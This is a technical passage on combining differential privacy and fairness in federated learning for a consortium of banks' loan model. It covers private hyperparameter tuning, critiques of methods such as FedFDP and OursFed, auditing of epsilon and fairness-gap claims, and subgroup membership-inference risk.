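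Mapping a frontier requires many training runs, so the banks should do it on public data. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues found similar frontiers on two face datasets used for the same task and suggest that a regulator could use one dataset to set limits for another. PUFFLE's census results are a reason for caution, since similar cuts in the gap reduced accuracy far more on the Dutch data than on the US data, although the task and the sensitive attribute were the same.

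Multi-objective search reduces the number of runs by using earlier results to choose which parameter values to try next. *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan, 2026) describes an earlier system, PFairDP, that used this method and found better frontiers than grid or random search on two datasets.

The paper's method adjusts the loss weights on prediction error, unfairness and privacy leakage. It trains the model to hide the sensitive attribute from an adversary, which gives no differential privacy guarantee. The published update for the loss weights divides each step by the recent size of its gradient, so all three weights grow by nearly the same amount, however much the losses differ.

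### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning on the private loans uses privacy budget, even if the banks publish only the settings they choose. Papernot and Steinke trained a simple classifier on 40 points, then added eight outliers. The best value of one setting changed, so anyone who saw that value could have inferred whether the outliers were in the data.

They offer a cheaper way to tune than adding up the charges of all the runs:

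1. Draw the number of runs at random from a chosen distribution.
2. In each run, pick settings at random from a fixed list and train with differential privacy.
3. Release only the best model and its settings, and keep the number of runs and all the other results secret.

The number of runs must be random because an observer who knows there were ten also learns from the winning score that the other nine did no better. With $\delta = 0$, the privacy loss from a fixed number of runs can grow in proportion to that number, whereas using a suitable random number at most doubles $\varepsilon$.

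For a charge of $\rho$ per run and an average of ten runs, one of their bounds gives

$$\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(10/\delta)} + 2\sqrt{3.6\rho}$$

At $\rho = 0.5$ per run, $\varepsilon$ rises from 5.3 to 7.9, whereas adding up $\rho$ over ten runs would give $\varepsilon = 20.2$. To keep $\varepsilon$ at 5.3, the banks would have to reduce $\rho$ per run to 0.22, which makes all the noise 1.5 times as large. The distribution behind this bound also gives a 27% chance of only one run, and the banks couldn't draw again if they didn't like the number. A Poisson distribution varies less, and it worked best when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a digit classifier.

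Federated learning poses a bigger obstacle, because the guarantee requires the runs that were not selected to stay secret, but the server and the banks see the updated model in every round of every run. The $\varepsilon$ of 7.9 would therefore apply only to outsiders who receive the final model. For the server and the banks, the privacy losses from all the runs add up.

The banks could avoid this by tuning on 10,000 of the loans and training the final model on the other 90,000, so that no record is used in both stages. But if ten tuning runs shared the privacy budget of 0.5, the noise per record would be about 28 times as large as in the final training, and the best settings could be very different between the two stages. Koskela and Kulkarni (2023), in *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, also tune on a random subset, then extrapolate the best values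 to the larger dataset. In their experiments, this consistently gave a better trade-off between privacy and accuracy than Papernot and Steinke's method.

Sometimes a lender wants to know the smallest $\varepsilon$ that still gives a good enough model. In *Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Ex-Post Guarantee*, Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2025) let the final privacy loss depend on which model is released. Their method can also choose the privacy budget during tuning, and at most doubles the original budget. *Near-Optimal Generalized Private Testing* (2026) covers the related problem of finding settings that pass a given test. If none pass, the privacy loss stays constant no matter how many settings were tried.

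Corbucci and colleagues' total $\varepsilon$ for PUFFLE covers only one training run, not the Bayesian search they used to choose its settings. That search rejected any model whose fairness gap on validation clients exceeded the target. They reshuffled the training and validation clients between searches and trained the final model on both, so the validation data weren't held out either. Papernot and Steinke's bound wouldn't apply here, because the search used earlier results to choose later settings.

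Yaghini and colleagues likewise used 200 runs to tune RaCO-DP and don't report the privacy loss from them. If each run had an $\varepsilon$ of 1 from Gaussian noise alone, releasing all 200 would bring the total to about 18. Random selection with an average of 200 runs would bring it to about 2. Their benchmark data were public, but a bank that used the same procedure on private data would have to report the larger figure unless it met all the conditions for the smaller one.

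### FedFDP's clipping and fairness parameter

In *FedFDP* (Ling, Fu and colleagues, 2024), each client uploads its noisy average loss as a fairness statistic along with its model. The privacy budget covers both uploads, and the statistic uses roughly an eighth of it with the paper's settings. The method aims to make the model's loss similar across clients, which does not ensure equal treatment of demographic groups.

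FedFDP multiplies each record's gradient $g$ by

$$\min\left(1 + \lambda\Delta,\; \frac{C}{\|g\|}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the record's loss minus the average loss over all clients and $C$ is the clipping bound. Records that the model predicts badly therefore get more weight. With $\lambda = 1$, $C = 1$ and an average loss of 0.5, a record with a loss of 0.9 has its gradient multiplied by 1.4, as long as the result is no longer than 1. If the gradient already has a length of 2, clipping cuts it to 1 whatever the value of $\lambda$. The worst-predicted records often have the longest gradients, so they may gain nothing.

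The formula also does not limit negative multipliers. With $\lambda = 10$ and a loss of 0.1, the multiplier is −3. A gradient of length 0.5 then becomes one of length 1.5 in the opposite direction, which is longer than the clipping bound, so the noise would be too small for the stated guarantee. Applying the limit to the multiplier's absolute value would prevent this.

Clients also clip each record's loss before averaging. They use the previous round's noisy average as the new limit, which uses no extra privacy budget. But clipping at the average lowers the next average. Suppose four records have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 2.2, and the model doesn't change. Ignoring noise, the client would upload 1.0, then 0.65, then 0.48, although the true average would still be 1.0. Multiplying the previous average by a fixed factor, such as 3, would leave more room for high losses.

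Ling and colleagues derive a best value of $\lambda$ by minimising an upper bound on the model's prediction error. The bound doesn't measure fairness, and it assumes a strongly convex loss, although their experiments use neural networks. Their formula has a positive solution only if every record's loss is above the average, which is impossible if the average is accurate. In their experiments, increasing $\lambda$ first reduced the differences between clients and then increased them, so a useful value can exist even though the formula doesn't find it.

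On three image datasets, at an $\varepsilon$ of 3.52, FedFDP reduced the variance of the clients' losses by 7% to 30% compared with the best alternative, and its accuracy was slightly higher. On handwritten digits, the remaining variance was $2.3 \times 10^{10}$, which is a standard deviation of about 150,000. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits would give every client a loss of only about 2.3. A few extremely overconfident mistakes must therefore dominate the variance, so the reductions are weak evidence of how often the model is right for each client.

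### Changing privacy and fairness settings during training

No published experiment seems to change both the privacy spending and the fairness tolerance over the rounds of one training run. Kiani and colleagues vary the spending but have no fairness constraint. Sun and colleagues adjust FedPF's fairness weights but keep the tolerance and the $\varepsilon$ for sensitive attributes constant. *RESFL* (2025), which also balances privacy, fairness and accuracy in federated learning, chooses one noise level for all 100 rounds. The closest methods compare as follows:

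| Method | Changes during a run | Stays fixed during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Spend-as-you-go | Each client's privacy spending | No fairness constraint |
| PUFFLE | Fairness weight | Target gap and noise levels |
| FedPF | Fairness weights | Tolerance and $\varepsilon$ for the attribute |
| RaCO-DP | Fairness weights | Tolerance and noise levels |
| FedFDP | Weight of each record and limit on losses | $\lambda$ and noise relative to the clipping bounds |
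| RESFL | Learning rate | Noise relative to the clipping bound |

Testing several tolerances or values of $\varepsilon$ in separate runs, as Corbucci and colleagues do, shows how the final results differ, but not whether changing these settings during training would help.

A joint schedule might help with measuring the gap. Later updates correct the weight, so errors in early measurements mostly fade by the end. If the banks gave each of the last five measurements three times as much charge as each of the first five, the local noise would be 2.8 points early and 1.6 points later. By the formula above, the fluctuation in the final gap would fall from 1.0 to about 0.8 points at the same total charge. A tolerance that starts loose would fit this schedule, since the early measurements wouldn't need to be precise.

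That calculation assumes a simple relationship between the weight and the gap, which may not hold in a real model. An experiment would have to compare constant and changing noise, each with a constant and a tightening tolerance, at the same total privacy loss. PUFFLE's erratic results suggest the experiment would also need many repeated runs and equally careful tuning for every combination.

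## Checking a trained model's privacy and fairness

The ten banks' finished model comes with two claims: an $\varepsilon$ of 5.3 for each past loan, and a global gap in approval rates of at most 5 points. A reviewer can't verify either claim from the model alone and also needs the training code, the logs of what each bank uploaded, and test applicants whom the banks kept out of training.

NIST's guidance on evaluating differential privacy, finalised in March 2025, is the current US reference for checking a privacy claim. It arranges the factors to examine in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common pitfalls in applying the mathematics. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. The guidance doesn't specify how much privacy is enough. Howarth, one of its authors, says that the balance between privacy and usefulness has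 to be decided separately for each use.

The checks in this table cover both claims:

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute $\varepsilon$ from code and logs | An upper limit on what the listed releases reveal about one record | Releases missing from the list, and faults in the code |
| List every upload | Whether the ledger is complete | Whether the uploaded figures are true |
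| Confirm the unit and the observer | Whose data the $\varepsilon$ covers, and against whom | Whether that protection is enough |
| Measure gaps on held-out applicants | A range for the gap among similar people | Gaps in groups too small to measure |
| Attack the model, group by group | A lower limit on each group's exposure | What a better attack would find |
| Recount some clients' figures | Whether those figures were accurate | The figures nobody recounted |

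### Recomputing epsilon

The reviewer should start from what the banks released rather than the privacy theorem in their documentation. For each kind of release, the reviewer needs four numbers: how much one record can change it, the standard deviation of the noise, how many times it was released, and the probability that a given record was included. In the banks' ledger, the noise on the gradient sums had a standard deviation of 10.8 times the clipping bound. This gives a privacy loss of $1/(2 \times 10.8^2) = 0.0043$ per round, or 0.43 over 100 rounds. The ledger's other releases bring the total to 0.5, so the claimed $\varepsilon$ is correct.

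Now suppose the logs show a gap measurement in every round, with the same noise each time. The measurements then contribute 0.5 instead of 0.05, which raises the total to 0.95 and $\varepsilon$ to 7.6. If a bank also uploaded its exact training accuracy, the formula gives no finite $\varepsilon$. The list of uploads should therefore come from the message format or the network traffic, because a ledger contains only the releases that someone remembered to record. People easily forget losses, early-stopping signals, counts of clipped gradients, and exact accuracy figures like those that PUFFLE's clients send.

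Sampling can make an even bigger difference. Abadi and colleagues' $\varepsilon$ of 1.26 for 10,000 steps (with $\delta = 10^{-5}$) relies on random sampling, so nobody knows which steps used a given record. If the code instead splits the data into 100 fixed batches and cycles through them in order, each record is used in 100 steps. With noise of four times the clipping bound, the total privacy loss, as measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy, is $100/(2 \times 4^2) = 3.1$, which guarantees only a much weaker $\varepsilon$ of 15.1.

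A reviewer can catch some coding errors by turning the noise off, adding one extreme artificial loan and measuring how much each upload changes. If any upload changes by more than the limit assumed in the ledger, the noise is too small. This test would expose a fairness penalty in which one record changes every other record's gradient. Passing it doesn't prove that the noise is large enough, because a different loan might have changed an upload more.

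The banks could also publish their privacy claim. NIST (2025) drafted a plan to host a public registry of differential privacy deployments, and Howarth's timetable put its launch at about August 2026. *Practitioners’ Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) builds on an early prototype that recorded basic attributes such as the privacy parameters, the unit of protection and the deployment model. Readers can learn from those attributes what a claim covers, but to recompute it they also need to know the noise and sampling used for each release.

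### Confidence intervals for the gaps

A model's fairness gap on its training data is a poor guide to its gap among new applicants. In one experiment in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2020), a neural network with a strict fairness constraint became fair on its training data largely by memorising it. Its equalised odds gap was 0.1 points on that data and 27.5 points on new data.

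On held-out applicants, the 95% interval for a difference between two approval rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ is approximately

$$(p_0 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0} + \frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + v}$$

where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes and $v$ is the variance that privacy noise adds to the difference. Suppose the final model approves 68% of the 10,000 older test applicants and 65% of the 2,000 younger ones. Under secure aggregation the privacy noise is negligible, and the interval for the global gap runs from 0.7 to 5.3 points. The banks' claim concerns only the upper end, so the reviewer can replace 1.96 with 1.645. The upper limit is then 4.9 points, and the model just passes.

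Local gaps are harder to verify. Say one bank has 400 test applicants, of whom 30 are under 30:

| Age band | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 370 | 259 | 70.0% |
| Under 30 | 30 | 20 | 66.7% |

Refusing one more younger applicant would have doubled the gap of 3.3 points. Sampling error alone gives a margin of 17.5 points either way. If the bank releases its four counts of approvals and refusals with the privacy loss of 0.1 listed in the ledger, each count has noise with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the margin grows to about 21 points. The interval then runs from −17 to 24 points, so the model might favour younger applicants at this bank or treat them far worse than the original model did overall.

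The reviewer should record this gap as unmeasured rather than as a pass. Even if the bank knew the older group's approval rate exactly and added no noise, it would need about 340 younger applicants to reduce the margin of error to 5 points. It could reach that number by collecting several years of applications or by combining its younger applicants with those of similar banks, although the combined figure would no longer describe this bank alone.

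Results for held-out applicants from the ten banks also provide little evidence about fairness at an eleventh. To claim that the model will be fair at new clients, the reviewer has to test it on clients that took no part in training, and the number of clients matters as well as the number of people. If five such banks had local gaps of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 points, the average would be 5, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 8.6. Testing more applicants at the same five banks would hardly narrow that interval.

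With only ten banks, holding out five is unrealistic. Training ten times and leaving out a different bank each time would use every loan in nine runs, for a total privacy charge of 4.5 and an $\varepsilon$ of about 19. The banks would do better to limit their claim to these ten banks. A phone company can hold out thousands of phones, divide them at random into 20 blocks and securely add up the counts in each block. It can calculate the interval from the variation between blocks. Each person is in only one block, so releasing separate totals for each block doesn't increase anyone's privacy loss.

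### How fairness can expose a group

Making a model fairer can make it easier to tell who was in the training data. Membership inference attacks do this by using the model's predictions, which are usually better for training records than for new ones. Chang and Shokri compared ordinary models with models constrained to satisfy equalised odds, measuring how often such an attack guessed correctly for each combination of group and outcome. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

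In an artificial dataset of 2,500 records, the subgroup that the ordinary model predicted worst made up about 2%. The constraint raised the model's accuracy for this subgroup from 48% to 81% on training records but only from 42% to 54% on new ones. The attack's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 68.3% for this subgroup and stayed at 52% to 54% for the other three. Using the same loss cut-off for everyone understated the risk, so a reviewer should use a separate cut-off for each subgroup.

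The pattern mostly held on real data. On a bank's marketing records, the attack's accuracy for customers under 25 with the favourable outcome, who were 0.7% of the total, rose from 64.5% to 70.7%. The largest increase, from 71.1% to 81.8%, was for white students with the unfavourable outcome in law school records. Chang and Shokri call this subgroup "unprivileged" because the model was less accurate for them than for the other group with the same outcome, so the term does not always mean a socially disadvantaged group.

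Those results came from decision trees with up to ten levels. With five levels, the same law school subgroup's figure rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%, but with 15 it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%. A logistic regression can memorise less of its training data, which is another reason for the banks to use it. Adjusting decisions after training lowered the risk in the artificial data, but did so by reducing another subgroup's accuracy from 85% to 48%.

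A larger study by Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, found no general rule that fairness raises privacy risk. They tested five fairness methods on several kinds of model and ten versions of six real datasets. The type of constraint Chang and Shokri used reduced risk the most for random forests but did poorly on single decision trees and neural networks. Reweighting reduced risk slightly for those models.

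The smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this with an approximation in which a person's effect on their own prediction is inversely proportional to the size of their group. Someone in a group of 100 would then have ten times as much effect on their own prediction as someone in a group of 1,000.

Differential privacy usually brought the attack to within 2 points of guessing, though accuracy for some subgroups fell below 5%. On records of US defendants, however, one under-represented subgroup kept that level of protection under only one of five fairness settings at an $\varepsilon$ of 3 and under none at 5, and it lost up to 49% in accuracy. These values of $\varepsilon$ cover only training, so a reviewer would also have to count the privacy loss from any earlier fairness step that used the exact records.

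### What the privacy charge rules out

The ten banks' ledger limits membership inference whatever the fairness penalty does. If every release carries Gaussian noise and the total charge is $\rho$, an attacker who starts with even odds can be right with a probability of at most

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\rho/2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho = 0.5$, this is 69%. It applies to every loan in every group and allows for anything else the attacker knows. The value of $\varepsilon$ alone is much less informative, because it has to cover other kinds of noise too. At 5.3, it allows the attacker to be right 99.5% of the time. Chang and Shokri quote a simpler limit, $(e^{\varepsilon} + \delta)/2$, which exceeds 100% once $\varepsilon$ is above 0.69.

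If an attack is right clearly more than 69% of the time over many attempts, the code or the ledger is wrong. If it does no better than guessing, a different attack might still succeed.

### When the fairness figures help the attacker

Many federated methods require clients to report their own group gaps. Bendoukha, Demirag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Federated Learning Framework*, show that reporting these gaps can help an attacker. The attacker trains a membership attack on stand-in models, and can use the target's gap to make those models about as unfair as the target. On US census data, this raised the attack's accuracy from 50% to 63%. The paper reports an improvement of around 19%, but the increase is 13 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms.

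Anyone who learns the weights that a server gives to clients can also tell which client's data are most exposed. When Bendoukha and colleagues trained a model on two clients with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the model responded to the second client's records almost as it did to records outside its training data.

To fix this, they encrypt both the updates and the gaps. Their method builds on FairFed, which gives a client more weight the closer its local gap is to the global one. Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate the weights and the weighted sum without decrypting anything, and a minimum number of clients must cooperate to decrypt the result. In tests with ten clients and 300 rounds, encryption added about 5% to the running time on tabular data and 2% on photographs.

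It is less clear how much this improves fairness. FairFed gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global gap, so if the global gap is 13 points, a client with no gap loses weight. The encrypted version replaces the original weighting formula with one that is easier to compute. With the settings in the experiments, a client 13 points away from the global gap keeps 98% of its weight, compared with 88% under the original formula, so the result is close to ordinary averaging. On the census data, the demographic parity gap ended between 1 and 12.6 points, depending on how unevenly the data were split, even though clients also corrected for bias locally.

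Bendoukha and colleagues argue that the small, roughly Gaussian errors in encrypted arithmetic provide differential privacy as a by-product. A reviewer should recompute $\varepsilon$ from the size of those errors before accepting this claim. The experiments used settings that keep the errors as small as possible, but privacy requires noise that is large compared with one record's effect. For example, if one record could move the combined model by 1 and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.01, the zero-concentrated differential privacy parameter $\rho$ for a single round would be $1^2/(2 \times 0.01^2) = 5{,}000$. The encryption would still hide each bank's update and fairness gap from the server, but the banks would see a decrypted model with almost no differential privacy.

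### Unequal exposure under one epsilon

$\varepsilon$ sets the same upper limit on privacy loss for everyone, but some groups can be much closer to it than others. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, score each record's risk as twice an attack's accuracy minus one, so random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. A group's risk is the average over its members, and the disparity is the difference in risk between the most and least exposed groups.

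The strictest way to measure a record's risk is to retrain the model many times with and without that record. For 600 records and 400 runs each, this would mean training 240,000 models. Yang and colleagues instead include or exclude each audited record at random in every run, so they can use the same 400 models for every record. They then choose a separate cut-off for each record. On handwritten digits, their group averages were close to those of the strict method, although results for single records could differ considerably.

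Older attacks had missed much of the disparity. For an ordinary network trained on the digits, the disparity was 1.2 or 2.5 points under the older attacks, depending on the attack, and 4.9 under the new measure. Differentially private training seemed not to help when judged by the older attacks, but under the new measure it reduced the disparity to 3.5 points. Yang and colleagues call their audit approximately worst-case, but this applies to records, not groups. If one member of a group of 100 had a risk of 90% and the others had none, the group's risk would be only 0.9 points. A reviewer should therefore also look at the most exposed records in each group.

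Yang and colleagues found that groups with a larger influence on the gradient were more exposed. Their remedy, DP-SGD-S, lowers the clipping bound for those groups and raises it for others. At an $\varepsilon$ of 10, on centralised data, it had these results:

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary private training | Accuracy, DP-SGD-S | Disparity, ordinary private training | Disparity, DP-SGD-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
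| Digits | 94.5% | 92.6% | 3.5 points | 2.9 points |
| US census | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0.27 points | 0.16 points |
| Law school | 89.7% | 89.6% | 0.59 points | 0.43 points |
| Face photographs | 86.8% | 84.6% | 1.2 points | 0.7 points |

On the tabular data, which most resemble the banks' loan data, the disparity was already below 1 point, so there was little to reduce. Reducing it could also make predictions less fair, since DP-SGD-S may lower the clipping bound for the same groups whose bound Xu, Du and Wu's method raises. Yang and colleagues report that DP-SGD-S neither made outcomes less fair nor removed existing unfairness.

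Anyone reusing the published algorithm should check that the clipping bound resets at each step. In the printed version, the largest group's bound becomes the starting point for the next step. With the default limit of 2, both the bound and the noise could double at every step.

The banks can't run this audit on their real loans because the privacy loss would be too high. Each loan would be used in about 200 of the 400 training runs, and at a privacy loss of 0.5 per run, the total would be about 100. Running the audit on public or synthetic loans would show whether the chosen model and settings tend to expose younger borrowers more, but not exactly how much more in the real data.

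### Clients that misreport their gaps

A recomputed $\varepsilon$ and a narrow confidence interval are both worthless for judging fairness if a bank makes up its counts. Secure aggregation makes this harder to detect, because the server sees only the total. Xin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OursFed*, consider a server that gives more weight and larger rewards to clients with smaller gaps. They show that clients then do best by claiming to be as fair as possible. (The "DP" in their paper means demographic parity. The method does not provide differential privacy.)

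OursFed offers clients a menu of contracts. Each one specifies a fairness score, a cost, an amount of data to contribute and a reward. The rewards should make every client prefer the contract that matches its true situation. Suppose data cost each bank 1 per 1,000 loans, Bank A has a true fairness score of 0.9 and Bank B has a score of 0.6. For data contributions of 10,000 and 4,000 loans, the published formula sets reward rates of 13.3 for claiming 0.9 and 6.7 for claiming 0.6. A bank receives the rate multiplied by its fairness score, so the profits are:

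| | Claims 0.9, contributes 10,000 loans | Claims 0.6, contributes 4,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A (true score 0.9) | 2 | 2 |
| Bank B (true score 0.6) | −2 | 0 |

Bank A gains nothing by lying and Bank B loses by it, but only because the formula multiplies the rate by the bank's true score, which the server doesn't know. If the server used the claimed score, Bank B could claim 0.9, receive 12 for loans that cost it 10, and make a profit of 2. The contract therefore needs an independent measurement of the gap to discourage lying.

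OursFed also makes the gap estimate less sensitive to accidental errors. It treats the sensitive attribute as a continuous value, such as exact age, and smooths approval rates across neighbouring values, so a few corrupted records have less effect. In a test on artificial data, the smoothed estimate stayed closer to the uncorrupted gap than the standard estimate did. Smoothing can't help if a client falsifies its whole report.

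Xin and colleagues report a 28.61% improvement in fairness with at most a 2.7% loss of accuracy, but these figures appear to be averages over two datasets. On the US defendants data, OursFed's unfairness score was 0.12, compared with 0.21 for the fairest established method in the test, and its accuracy was about 5 points below that of the most accurate method. On census data, the score fell only from 0.13 to 0.12, with no loss of accuracy. Xin and colleagues tested the contracts only on artificial client types, so there is no evidence yet that real clients would respond to them by telling the truth.

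For ten banks, recounting is simpler. After the banks submit their figures, the reviewer picks a few banks at random, runs the model on the original application files inside each one and compares the counts. Privacy noise can't credibly explain a large discrepancy, such as a difference of 20 when the noise has a standard deviation of 2.2. The reviewer should also draw the test applicants from the bank's full list of applications, because a bank that chooses the applicants itself can report accurate counts for an unusually favourable sample.
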